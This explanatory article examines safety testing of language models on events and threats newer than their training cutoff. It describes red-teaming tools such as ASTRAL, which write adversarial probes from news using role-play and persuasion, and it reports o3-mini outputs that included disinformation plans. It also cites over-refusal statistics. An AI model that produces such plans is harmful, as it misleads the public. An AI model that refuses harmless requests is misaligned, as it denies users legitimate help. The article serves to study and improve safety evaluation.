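# Testing AI model safety on recent events and newly emerged threats

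## What it means to test a model on harms newer than its training

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. It gets this ability, and most of its information about the world, from training on a huge collection of text. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which that collection includes little or no text. People keep using the model for months or years after its cutoff and ask it about events since then. Anything that became known after a model's cutoff is post-cutoff for that model.

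Safety testing checks whether a model's output could hurt someone. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, contrasts it with ordinary testing, which measures things like accuracy, fluency and reasoning. A fluent answer can still be toxic, biased or misleading. A small part of safety testing covers recent events and emerging threats (ways of causing harm that have recently appeared or become common).

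### How a model gets a cutoff and learns to refuse

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text; in post-training, the developer turns that predictor into an assistant. Anthropic (2026) describes its recent Claude models this way. The cutoff comes mainly from pretraining. A developer can add newer text later, but Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMLagBench* that this is often impractical for large models and can damage what the model has already learned, so major updates are rare. Even a new model is somewhat behind. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed June 2026 as the cutoff for all four current Claude models.

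Models learn to refuse during post-training. Developers collect prompts that ask for something harmful, attach a refusal to each, mix these pairs with ordinary questions and answers, and train the model to imitate the replies. For a prompt x with target reply y, training lowers the sum of −log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where π is the probability the model assigns to each next piece of the reply. This doesn't take many refusal examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which a mix with about 5% refusal pairs was often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. An experiment in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) used 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection, with eight short refusals used in rotation, and added 80 harmless instructions.

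The model therefore has to extend a pattern from examples, and that pattern can be shallow. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that training on stock refusal phrases made models rely on superficial cues and refuse harmless questions that contained a risky-looking word. Training only on explanations of why a request is harmful reduced those false refusals while keeping a similar level of safety. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes the opposite error, in which the company's refusal-trained model o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question but then refused a request for the same information in more suspicious wording.

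OpenAI changed the training target for GPT-5. The reward for a reply became r = h × s, where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, each from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe reply gets zero reward however helpful it is, while a reply that gives general information but leaves out the dangerous detail can still get a substantial reward. Under either method, the examples and written policies come from a particular period and reflect the harms of that period.

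### How testers check the result

Testers usually use a static benchmark, a set of test prompts, or probes, that its makers fix when they publish it. Companies also run fixed sets in-house. Anthropic has one with 600 election requests, half of them harmful and half legitimate. Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all the harmful requests and refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones. The advantage of fixed probes is that two models, or two versions of one model, face exactly the same questions.

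Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so testers usually rely on a judge model, a second language model that labels each reply safe or unsafe. Careful testers measure how often the judge is wrong. Pęzik and colleagues compared their judge, which scores factual answers, with two human annotators on 500 questions and found agreement of 0.81 and 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A judge also has a knowledge cutoff. This matters little when testers give it the correct answer, as Pęzik and colleagues did, but it could matter a lot when the judge must decide only whether a reply is dangerous and the danger emerged after the cutoff.

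Retrieval means fetching documents and putting them in the model's input so that it can use text it was not trained on, as when a chatbot searches the web for this morning's news. Pęzik and colleagues warn that retrieval helps only in part, because the system may not recognize that a question depends on the date, or may search and get incomplete results.

### Four kinds of new matter, three ways to fail

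Post-cutoff matter comes in four main kinds, each of which turns up in perfectly innocent questions:

- Events: deaths, elections, appointments, changes in the law. Someone asks when Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive (November 2022).
- Substances: drugs, supplements and additives that have newly come into use. A parent asks whether a new brand of caffeine pouch is suitable for a teenager.
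- Software flaws: mistakes in programs that attackers can exploit until users install a repair. A shop owner asks whether this week's update to the shop's website software is urgent.
- Scams: fraud that follows a new script. Someone asks whether a text message about an unpaid parking fee is genuine.

Tests on new harms often mix three failures. Most safety benchmarks test for one of them, in which the model helps with a harmful request that it does not recognise as harmful. For instance, a model may treat a new street name for a drug like the name of any other unfamiliar product. Testers report this failure as an unsafe rate, the share of probes whose responses the judge labels unsafe.

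A model can also cause harm by giving outdated protective advice, even when the person asking means no harm and the reply looks responsible. Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in manufacturing workers required intervention. The model relied on older American workplace standards with higher, less protective thresholds, and did not mention that its knowledge might be old. The European Union had made 15 its limit in February 2024, some months after the model's measured cutoff. This is a single anecdote, and how bad the advice was depends partly on where the workers were, since an EU limit does not bind an American factory. But a judge that scanned the reply for dangerous content would probably have passed it.

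The remaining failure is to deny or misreport a real event. The boxer George Foreman died on March 21, 2025. Pęzik and colleagues imagine a model that, when asked when Foreman died, says he is still alive as of 2025, and they point out that their judge might score this plausible reply highly. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates stale recall, an answer that used to be true, from confabulation, an answer the model makes up. Of the six models in that study, Llama 2 had the earliest cutoff and produced the most of both, partly because an earlier cutoff leaves more later years to ask about.

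One score cannot cover all these cases because the right behaviour differs. A model should refuse a harmful request, answer the question about lead with a warning about the answer's date, and say "I don't know" when asked about an unknown event. A model that declined everything would have an unsafe rate of zero but would give the lead worker no answer. Models also differ in how readily they decline. On questions about events after their last measured cutoff, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the time and its small Gemma 3 4B only 13%, although Pęzik and colleagues had told every model to write "I don't know" when it did not know.

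### Why fixed test sets age

A static benchmark reflects what its makers considered dangerous when they wrote it. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool that writes probes from live news, reports that only one of the 839 drug-related entries in BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, mentioned fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that has caused a great many overdose deaths. The entries dealt mostly with older drugs such as cocaine and methamphetamine. Fentanyl was nearly absent even though BeaverTails holds some 330,000 pairs of prompts and responses in 14 categories, according to *Every Sample Counts* (2026).

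The count measures what the test set covers, not how any model behaves. Fentanyl had been in the news for years before anyone compiled BeaverTails, so models had plenty of text about it and may well refuse the harmful requests, but a tester can't find that out from this dataset. If a fixed set can nearly miss a drug that prominent, it cannot cover one that appears after publication.

Publishing a test also makes it less useful over time, because its prompts can end up in the training data of later models. Developers sometimes include them deliberately, for good reason. *Every Sample Counts* drew its safety-training examples from BeaverTails, and the refusal experiment in *Before Retrieval Begins* trained on 80 HarmBench requests and tested on a separate 296. Without that separation, a model may refuse the test prompts while its score gives little indication of how it handles other prompts.

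Benchmarks also leak into training data by accident. People quickly copy new ones into code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes, and developers who collect text from the web then struggle to filter out every copy. The most direct evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which gave four base models (models before post-training) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. Some produced other questions from the same test, with reference answers, none of which had been in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, against 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. When leaked items earned no credit, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first of the four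 to last.

Those are tests of ability, and the size of the effect on safety scores could be quite different. A harmful prompt that leaks without a refusal attached does not necessarily teach a model to refuse. But safety prompts can enter the training data in the same way, and some test makers guard against this. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes 12,000 practice prompts for its AILuminate safety benchmark and keeps another 12,000 private for the official test. MLCommons says that hidden prompts help prevent overfitting to the test. Hidden prompts must still be sent to the model during testing, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes no-logging protocols and contracts as the traditional protection at that step. Secrecy does not keep a benchmark from becoming obsolete, so its makers also have to keep updating it after release.

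### Why a cutoff is hard to date

To test a model on post-cutoff matter, a tester has to know where the cutoff lies. The developer's stated date is a start, but there may be two of them. Model pages such as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) list a training data cutoff and also a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which marks the end of the period that the model knows well and can be trusted on. Both are June 2026 for Fable 5.1. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5 the reliable date is February 2025, while the training text ran until July 2025 according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*

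LLMLagBench measures a model's training cutoff from its answers to questions about past news. Pęzik and colleagues started with about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a model draft about 8,400 questions, and manually selected the 1,713 that nobody could reliably have answered before the news broke, or about seven per week. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. The PELT algorithm then divides the scores, in date order, into stretches with a steady average. Each extra division adds a penalty, so the algorithm marks a break only where the average clearly shifts.

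Asking a model for its training cutoff is unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, but OpenAI states July 2024 and the measured break is at September 2023. xAI's Grok 4 gave a date about a year too early.

A model often has no single cutoff date. Of the 35 models in the study, 22 showed two or more breaks. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may reflect separate phases of training. There is reason to doubt this for some of them, because eleven of the 22 models, from nine companies, have their first break in the same eight days of February 2023. Nine companies' training schedules are unlikely to align so closely, so a better explanation would be harder questions from that point on, or some change in the public web text that all the companies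 use.

The final drop can also be gradual. On the later online leaderboard from Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, which has a stated cutoff of August 2025, averages 1.5 on events from December 2024, 0.21 on those from March 2025 and zero on those from June.

The measured end of a model's knowledge also depends on the subject of the questions. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test using 2,226 dated American financial facts, such as monthly inflation figures and share prices. For GPT-5, the measured end of knowledge matched OpenAI's stated date of September 2024. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, ten quarters before Meta's stated date and about two years before the last break that LLMLagBench finds in the same model. Exact monthly figures are harder to retain than headline news, which probably explains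 much of the gap. A little-known drug warning may be closer to an inflation figure than to headline news in how hard it is to retain.

Qian and colleagues also tried telling models to answer as if it were an earlier date, which would let testers compare the same model with and without later knowledge if it worked. With GPT-5, the instruction cut the share of answers that claimed prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. The model was still using the later knowledge, so testers who want to see how a model behaves without that knowledge need one that never learned it.

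## Why a knowledge cutoff could make a model safer or less safe

A model whose cutoff predates a new danger was not trained on details that would help someone cause harm or on warnings that would help people avoid it. The missing warnings could make the model less safe, while the missing details could make it safer. Both effects can occur in the same model, which might agree to help with a new danger more often than with an old one but give worse help. Whether a tester finds the model more or less safe therefore depends on whether they count refusals or check the details in its answers.

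### How a cutoff could make a model less safe

A model that does not recognise a drug's new street name may mistake the drug for an energy drink and, if someone asks how many to have at a party, suggest a number.

If models often respond unsafely because they don't recognize a new name, the rate of unsafe responses should be higher for new items than for comparable old ones when the name is the only sign of danger. The gap should also shrink when the prompt explains what the item is. If it doesn't, unfamiliar names are probably not the cause.

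The argument assumes that a model refuses once it recognises a danger, and many models don't. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared models' knowledge of hazardous chemistry with how often they refused harmful chemistry requests. Some of the knowledgeable models refused 60% to 90% of the time, but most refused less than 40%. A model that readily helps with harmful requests about old dangers can't get much worse on new ones, so a gap between old and new should appear mainly in models that reliably refuse the old requests.

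Protective advice also becomes outdated, as with the threshold for lead in workers' blood. Testing for this requires harmless questions. If the cutoff is the cause, a model should give more outdated answers than usual only where the official guidance changed after that date.

A model may also mistake a true report for a false one, and tell someone that a genuine product recall is a rumour. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) first confirmed that five recent models had no information about 20 events from 2026. Asked whether passages of news from that year were fabricated, the models answered yes for invented articles but also for nearly half of the genuine news. Asking about fabrication makes a yes more likely, and without a comparison with older news it is hard to tell how much of the error came from the cutoff. If the cutoff contributed, models should call genuine older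 reports fabricated less often.

A model can sometimes use older knowledge to reject false claims about events after its cutoff. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged false claims about eight events it did not know. Of the 240 false claims in the final set, it reported that general knowledge was enough to reject 122 and that it had no basis for judging 108. Even without recent news, for example, it can doubt that the World Economic Forum implants microchips in people. The researchers selected the claims and the model was reporting on itself, so these counts don't measure how often general knowledge is enough. But they suggest that plausible claims, which include most true reports, are the hardest to judge.

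### Whether refusal depends on the name

A model may not need to recognise a product's name to refuse a harmful request about it. Someone who asks how to sell a product to schoolchildren without their parents finding out has given the model enough reason to refuse, whatever the product is. If a model refuses based on the stated purpose or the type of harm, it should also refuse when the name is unfamiliar, and the rate of unsafe responses should be about the same for old and new items.

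OpenAI's o3 behaved somewhat like this when it refused a suspiciously worded request after answering a neutral one for the same information. The example also shows the weakness of relying on stated purpose, because if a person doesn't reveal the purpose, the model can judge the request only by the name and the topic.

Measurements inside models partly support the idea. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) recorded the internal activity of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on matched harmful and harmless prompts in 11 categories, such as fraud and privacy violations. The average difference in activity between harmful and harmless prompts gives a vector for each category, and the average difference across a mix of categories gives a general harm vector. Removing the part of a category's vector that lies along the general vector leaves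 the signal specific to that category. Adding some of these category signals to the models' activity on harmless prompts made the models judge the prompts harmful or refuse them, but the effect varied a lot by category and model.

If refusal carries over to new names, one would expect to find a general harm signal. The category signals suggest that it also helps to know what kind of thing a name refers to. In one matched pair, both prompts ask for a plan to grow a crop at a hidden indoor site, but the harmful one says "illegal cannabis" and the harmless one says "heirloom tomatoes". If the plant were unfamiliar and the word "illegal" were missing, a model would have almost no way to tell that the request was harmful.

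A model that refused every request on a risky topic would block many requests that use names coined after its cutoff, but it would block harmless questions too. On *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.8% of the harmless requests and only 54.5% of the harmful ones. GPT-5.4 did better but still refused 26% of the harmless requests.

### How a cutoff could make a model safer

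The opposing argument is that a model cannot pass on a fact it never learned. *Deep Ignorance*, a post from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, uses bomb-making as an example. Someone building a bomb would get little useful help from a model that had never learned how bombs are made, even if the model refused nothing. A cutoff would offer the same protection against, say, misuse of a software flaw that became known after the cutoff.

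This predicts that a model will give fewer correct dangerous details about new items than about old ones. The unsafe rate might not show this difference at all, because a judge model may label any answer that complies with the request as unsafe, and a judge with an old cutoff can't check the details.

A model may make up answers about events after its cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of Pęzik and colleagues' questions about news after its last measured cutoff, but GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of the questions about news after its own. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.19 out of 2 on those questions, so most of its attempts were wrong. The harm from an invented answer depends on who is at risk. Made-up attack code will probably fail to run, but a made-up dose could kill the person who asked for it.

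A capable model might also work out the missing details from older knowledge. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models could infer facts that were only implicit in their training text. In one task, a model inferred from scattered hints that an unnamed city was Paris. Such inference was unreliable, especially in smaller models, but current models reason much better than those of 2024. A cutoff should offer the least protection against new items that closely resemble old ones, such as a drug similar to an existing one or a new flaw of a familiar type, because the model has more to infer from.

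The model can also get the details from a web search or a document that the user pastes in. It then doesn't need to have learned them in training, and safety depends on whether it refuses the request.

### Experiments that remove knowledge on purpose

Researchers can deliberately keep a model ignorant of a topic by filtering text about it out of the training data. They then compare this model with one trained on all the data. Some companies also filter their data. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI reported removing hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of a model it released for download. But companies publish few details, and few outside groups can afford to train models from scratch.

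In the most thorough public experiment, described in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text) each. Their strict filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. A gentler filter passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored many of the harmless ones.

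The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public four-choice test of biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore left out questions that other models could get right from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

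The strict filter cut accuracy from 43.0% to 35.4% in the multiple-choice format and from 36.3% to 24.4%, no better than guessing, in the harder one. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 44.9% to 43.2%. With the gentler filter in the final stage, MMLU accuracy stayed at 44.8% and the biology scores still fell almost as far overall.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, found a smaller effect at Anthropic. Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data lowered accuracy on related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. The drop was modest, partly because the unfiltered model also knew little about these subjects.

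#### What happened when the information came back

O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models the missing information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and tested each model with and without the abstract in its input. The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract and close to the unfiltered model with it, though EleutherAI notes that a small gap remained.

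This is strong evidence that a model can use a fact it hasn't learned if the fact appears in its input. But the test was designed to be easy. The model was always given the right abstract, and a nonexpert could answer the questions from it, which is much easier than carrying out a dangerous plan. A real search may return the wrong page or nothing useful. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that someone who can find the page with a search tool may not need the model's help to read it.

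Circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts the model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up, did better on this test. It kept models from answering even when they were given the abstract. Because it reacts to the topic, its protection against a new danger would depend on the model connecting the new name with the old topic.

Further training can restore the knowledge too. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, far more than it took to undo circuit breaking. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering and suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much medical text to relearn it as after filtering alone.

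#### The 2026 studies and larger models

Several studies in 2026 tested whether filtering still works as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. For some models they removed whole medical documents from the training data, and for others only the tokens that made up medical words and phrases. Filtering set larger models back further on medicine, compared with unfiltered models of the same size. For the largest models, removing documents had the same effect on medical performance as cutting training compute by a factor of about 30, and removing tokens had the same effect as cutting it by a factor of more than 7,000.

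The filtered models often produced bad answers instead of "I don't know." Some were repetitive nonsense, and others were fluent but false, such as one that linked dry lips to cancer. The models were small by current standards, which no doubt made the answers worse, but false answers like these could undo the safety benefit of the missing knowledge.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, got a similar result without training a separate model for each topic. They gave a model a small module for each of four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language) and directed much of what it learned about each subject into that module. With a module switched off, the model performed much like one trained without that subject. Researchers can therefore come close to testing the same model with and without a body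 of knowledge, which they could not do by instructing a model to forget. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the loss on removed subjects increased, while the loss on other subjects stayed small.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and measured how well the models ranked the effects of mutations. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the rank correlation on viral proteins by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for filtered ones. Filtering therefore reduced performance more in larger models, but the filtered models still improved with size, presumably because they learned something relevant from other proteins. Further training on the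 missing sequences restored the largest model's performance for about $80 of computing time.

#### How far filtering resembles a cutoff

The filtering experiments probably overstate how much a cutoff protects, because filtering removes most of a subject from the training data while a cutoff removes only the latest part. A model trained before this year's software flaws were published was still trained on text about thousands of earlier ones. The overstatement is probably greatest when the new material closely resembles older text.

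They also provide little evidence about refusal. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions or refuse requests, so we can't tell from the drop in biology scores whether ignorance makes a model more willing to help. Rathi and Radford tested refusal by giving models examples of refusing medical questions and answering general ones, then asking new questions of both kinds. The model trained with only medical tokens filtered out refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered the general ones. The model trained with whole documents filtered out learned the distinction poorly and refused general questions almost as often as medical ones.

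Rathi and Radford suggest that the successful model had learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That could be useful after a cutoff, but the result may not carry over. A cutoff removes whole documents, as in the version that worked badly. The researchers also supplied example refusals on the missing subject, which a developer cannot do for a drug that does not exist yet.

O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which removing toxic text from training data sometimes left safety-trained models easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harm. If they are right, a cutoff should protect best against harms that require exact facts, such as the details of a software flaw, and do little against new scams, which mostly require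 persuasive writing.

### What each argument predicts

In the table, "new" means after the model's knowledge cutoff. Search could help a model recognise a new danger but also supply the details it lacked, so turning search on could improve the refusal results and worsen the detail results.

| Argument | What to count | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not recognise new names | Unsafe replies when only the name signals danger | More for new items | Gap shrinks if search explains the name |
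| Refusal follows purpose or type of harm | Unsafe replies when the prompt makes either clear | Same for old and new | Same for old and new |
| Protective advice goes stale | Outdated answers to harmless questions | More for new items | Gap shrinks if search finds current advice |
| True reports look false | Genuine reports that the model rejects | More for new items | Gap shrinks if search finds confirmation |
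| The model cannot give details it never learned | Correct dangerous details | Fewer for new items | Gap shrinks if search finds the details |
| The model invents details | False details that could hurt someone | More for new items | Gap shrinks if search finds the facts |
| The model works details out from older knowledge | Correct dangerous details | Nearly as many for new items that resemble old ones | Little change for those items |

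## Experiments that write test prompts from live news

A language model can keep a safety test current by looking up the news and writing new test prompts from it. The main published example is ASTRAL, a tool that researchers at Mondragon University and the University of Seville released in January 2025. They used it to test seven models in late 2024, then OpenAI's o3-mini before its release and a version of DeepSeek-R1.

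The researchers also ran probes written without news on the seven models and on o3-mini. Overall, using news made little difference to how safely the models responded, but Llama 2, an older model from Meta, gave more than twice as many unsafe responses when the probes drew on news.

### How ASTRAL writes and judges a probe

ASTRAL starts from a grid of 14 harm categories, 6 writing styles and 5 persuasion techniques. The categories come from BeaverTails and include drugs and weapons, privacy violations, terrorism, and politics. The styles include slang, misspellings and role-play, and the persuasion techniques include citing an expert and presenting a false fact. ASTRAL writes three prompts for each of the 420 combinations, or 1,260 in all. This keeps the test balanced, whereas older test sets tend to have many prompts about fraud and few about cruelty to animals.

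GPT-3.5, a model from OpenAI, writes the probes. It has three aids:

- 20 stored prompts for each harm category, all of which had already drawn an unsafe response from GPT-3.5
- three examples of each writing style and persuasion technique
- a tool that searches recent news on the web

ASTRAL sends each probe to the model under test and passes the response to a judge model, which is also GPT-3.5. The judge labels the response safe, unsafe or unknown and gives a reason. It receives only the response, not the probe, and its instructions tell it not to check whether the information is correct.

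In a later description of the tool, Ugarte and colleagues follow one probe through these steps. The grid specified a political probe with technical language and a false premise. The generator found news of Donald Trump's proposal to make Canada the 51st American state and wrote a request for a covert disinformation campaign to support it. In this example, GPT-3.5 was both the model under test and the judge. It supplied a plan for the campaign and then labelled the plan unsafe.

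A model could refuse this probe even if its training data never mentioned the proposal, because the probe itself asks for disinformation. That is a familiar type of harm even when the event is new, so this test is easier than one that uses a new street name for a drug.

### What news search added in 2024

To see what each aid contributed, Ugarte and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write three sets of 1,260 test prompts. For the first set, the model had only the stored prompts. For the second, it also had the style and persuasion examples, and for the third, it had news search as well. As a baseline, they added 1,260 prompts from BeaverTails, 90 from each category.

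They ran every set on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. Developers have long since replaced all seven, so the scores are weak evidence about the models people use now, but the comparison between the sets is still useful.

With news search, the seven models gave 1,126 unsafe responses out of 8,820. Without it, but with the other two aids, they gave 1,121. Llama 2 gave more unsafe responses with news search (54, compared with 21 without it), while the other six models together gave slightly fewer (1,072, compared with 1,100).

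The paper also reports that ASTRAL found nearly twice as many unsafe responses as the BeaverTails prompts did, and its abstract attributes this partly to web browsing. The counts don't support that, because the probes written without news did just as well against the baseline. Most of the advantage must come from something else, and the stored prompts are an obvious candidate because the researchers had picked ones that had worked before. The style examples also helped with some models, raising the count from 216 to 271 for GPT-3.5 and from 267 to 368 for Mistral.

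### Whether older models did worse

Ugarte and colleagues suggest that news-based probes work better on older models, which have had no training on the events. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, 16 months before the experiment, and the version of Vicuna they used came out in October 2023. Both gave more unsafe responses with news search. The versions of Mistral and Llama 3 were newer, from March and April 2024.

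The jump for Llama 2 is too big to put down to chance. Its unsafe rate went from 1.7% to 4.3%, and if the two sets were equally hard for it, a gap that large would turn up less than once in a thousand experiments, even allowing for the fact that it is the largest of seven. (This treats the probes as independent. Several may draw on the same news story, which makes the true odds somewhat less extreme.)

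Model age is a much weaker explanation. It relies on release dates, but the knowledge cutoff is what matters, and the time between the two varies by model. It also doesn't fit GPT-3.5, which was older than Llama 2 but whose count barely changed, from 271 to 265. Ugarte and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's continuing post-training protected its models. They may be right, but then a model's age alone would not predict the effect.

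Llama 3 doesn't fit well either. It was one of the newest models in the test, yet its count rose from 56 to about 71. The rise could be chance, since one that large would happen about one time in six if news made no difference. All seven models came out by May 2024, so the American election that November, which many of the political probes mention, was new to all of them. An older model would know less of the background, but it isn't clear why that should matter so much for Llama 2 and so little for GPT-3.5.

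With news search on, privacy violations became the category with the most unsafe responses for both Llama models. News about privacy is often about companies accused of misusing people's data. One of the news-based prompts is a question about how Meta has illegally tracked children online, and a model that lists the accusations is describing a public controversy, not helping anyone spy on a child. If many of Llama 2's extra unsafe responses were like this, they reflect the change of topic and the judge's strictness more than the model's age. When the group next compared models, in early 2025, nobody had checked Llama 2's unsafe labels by hand.

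### The pre-release test of o3-mini

In January 2025 the same group tested a beta version of o3-mini and reported the results in *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI had invited outside researchers to try its models before release, in addition to its own testing and that of the American and British AI safety institutes (OpenAI, *Early access for safety testing*).

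The group reused its three sets of probes from November 2024 and wrote a fourth in January 2025, using news search and writing 15 probes for each combination in the grid. The four sets contained 10,080 probes in total. GPT-3.5 was again the judge, but this time the researchers read every response it labelled unsafe or unknown and confirmed 87 as unsafe.

OpenAI's system blocked many probes before they reached the model, returning a message about a policy violation. The researchers counted each blocked probe as a safe response, so the results describe o3-mini and this filter together. The last column of the table excludes the blocked probes.

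| Probe set | Probes | Blocked | Got through | Confirmed unsafe | Unsafe rate, all probes | Unsafe rate, those that got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored prompts only | 1,260 | 707 | 553 | 8 | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| With style examples | 1,260 | 762 | 498 | 9 | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| With style examples and news, November 2024 | 1,260 | 565 | 695 | 15 | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| With style examples and news, January 2025 | 6,300 | 2,457 | 3,843 | 55 | 0.9% | 1.4% |

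Arrieta and colleagues conclude that o3-mini seems safer than OpenAI's earlier models. On the three November sets, the judge flagged 49 of o3-mini's responses as unsafe, against 166 for GPT-4 and 215 for GPT-4o. But the filter stopped more than half of the probes sent to o3-mini, and the earlier models were tested without it. The researchers say the filter may have played an important role, and they didn't know whether OpenAI would keep it after the beta.

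#### A worked example

The second and third rows of the table allow a fairly direct comparison, since the researchers made both sets in the same month with the same grid and examples. They used news search only for the set in the third row.

If blocked probes count as safe, the unsafe rate is 9 / 1,260 = 0.7% without news and 15 / 1,260 = 1.2% with it. News appears to make the system about two-thirds worse. Most of that increase comes from the filter, however, which blocked 60% of the probes written without news and only 45% of those written with it. For the probes that reached o3-mini, the calculation is:

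- without news: 1,260 − 762 = 498 got through, and 9 / 498 = 1.8%
- with news: 1,260 − 565 = 695 got through, and 15 / 695 = 2.2%

Such a small gap could easily be chance. The news set supplied 695 of the 1,193 probes that got through, or 58%. If news made no difference to o3-mini, about 14 of the 24 unsafe responses would be expected to come from that set, and 15 did. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in unsafe response rates runs from about 1.2 percentage points lower with news to 1.9 points higher. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, a small decrease in the unsafe response rate, or a rough doubling of it. Reliably detecting a true gap of this size would take around 25,000 unblocked probes in each set.

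Even the larger gap, 15 unsafe responses against 9 over all probes, is weak evidence, because 24 tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 31% of the time.

The difference in blocking is far too large to be chance. The filter may have failed to detect new kinds of danger, or the news-based probes may have been milder, in which case letting more of them through was correct. People could settle this by rating how harmful each probe is without knowing which set it came from, but Arrieta and colleagues report no such ratings.

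The filter also makes it harder to compare 1.8% with 2.2%. It removes the most obviously harmful probes, and it removed more from one set than from the other, so the remaining probes in the two sets may not be equally harmful.

The last row of the table gives further reason to doubt that fresh news is hard for o3-mini. The January probes drew on the most recent events, such as Trump's inauguration and the ceasefire in Gaza. The unsafe rate among those that got through was 1.4%, about the same as for probes written from stored prompts alone.

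### Whether the political answers were harmful

Of the 55 confirmed unsafe responses in the January set, 29 were in the category for controversial topics and politics. Each category had 450 probes, so the unsafe rate was 6.4% for politics and about 0.4% for the other categories combined. Terrorism and organised crime came next, with 10 unsafe responses. In the November news set, only 2 of the 90 political probes drew an unsafe response.

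Arrieta and colleagues take this as a sign that recent controversies can trigger unsafe responses, and point to the many test prompts about Trump's pardons for people convicted over the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Trump issued those pardons on January 20, 2025, only days before the test, so they certainly came after o3-mini's training cutoff.

It is less clear that the responses could hurt anyone. The judge's stated reason was that they contained suggestions that could "undermine the rule of law, shake public trust in governance" and deepen polarisation. The same could be said of many newspaper columns for or against the pardons. The researchers also discussed a response that gave arguments for letting civilians use firearms. They acknowledge that civilian firearm use is less widely accepted in Spain, where they work, than in some other countries, and that a different team might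 have labelled the response differently. Three of the researchers discussed the borderline cases until they agreed.

Some political responses are much easier to condemn. The examples the group later published from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 included two plans for misleading the public about politics, one with fabricated statistics and fake experts. Such plans would be harmful no matter how recent the election was.

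Arrieta and colleagues do not say how many of the 29 were plans like these and how many were opinion or analysis. If none of the 29 counted as harmful, the January total would drop from 55 to 26, and the unsafe rate among probes that got through from 1.4% to 0.7%.

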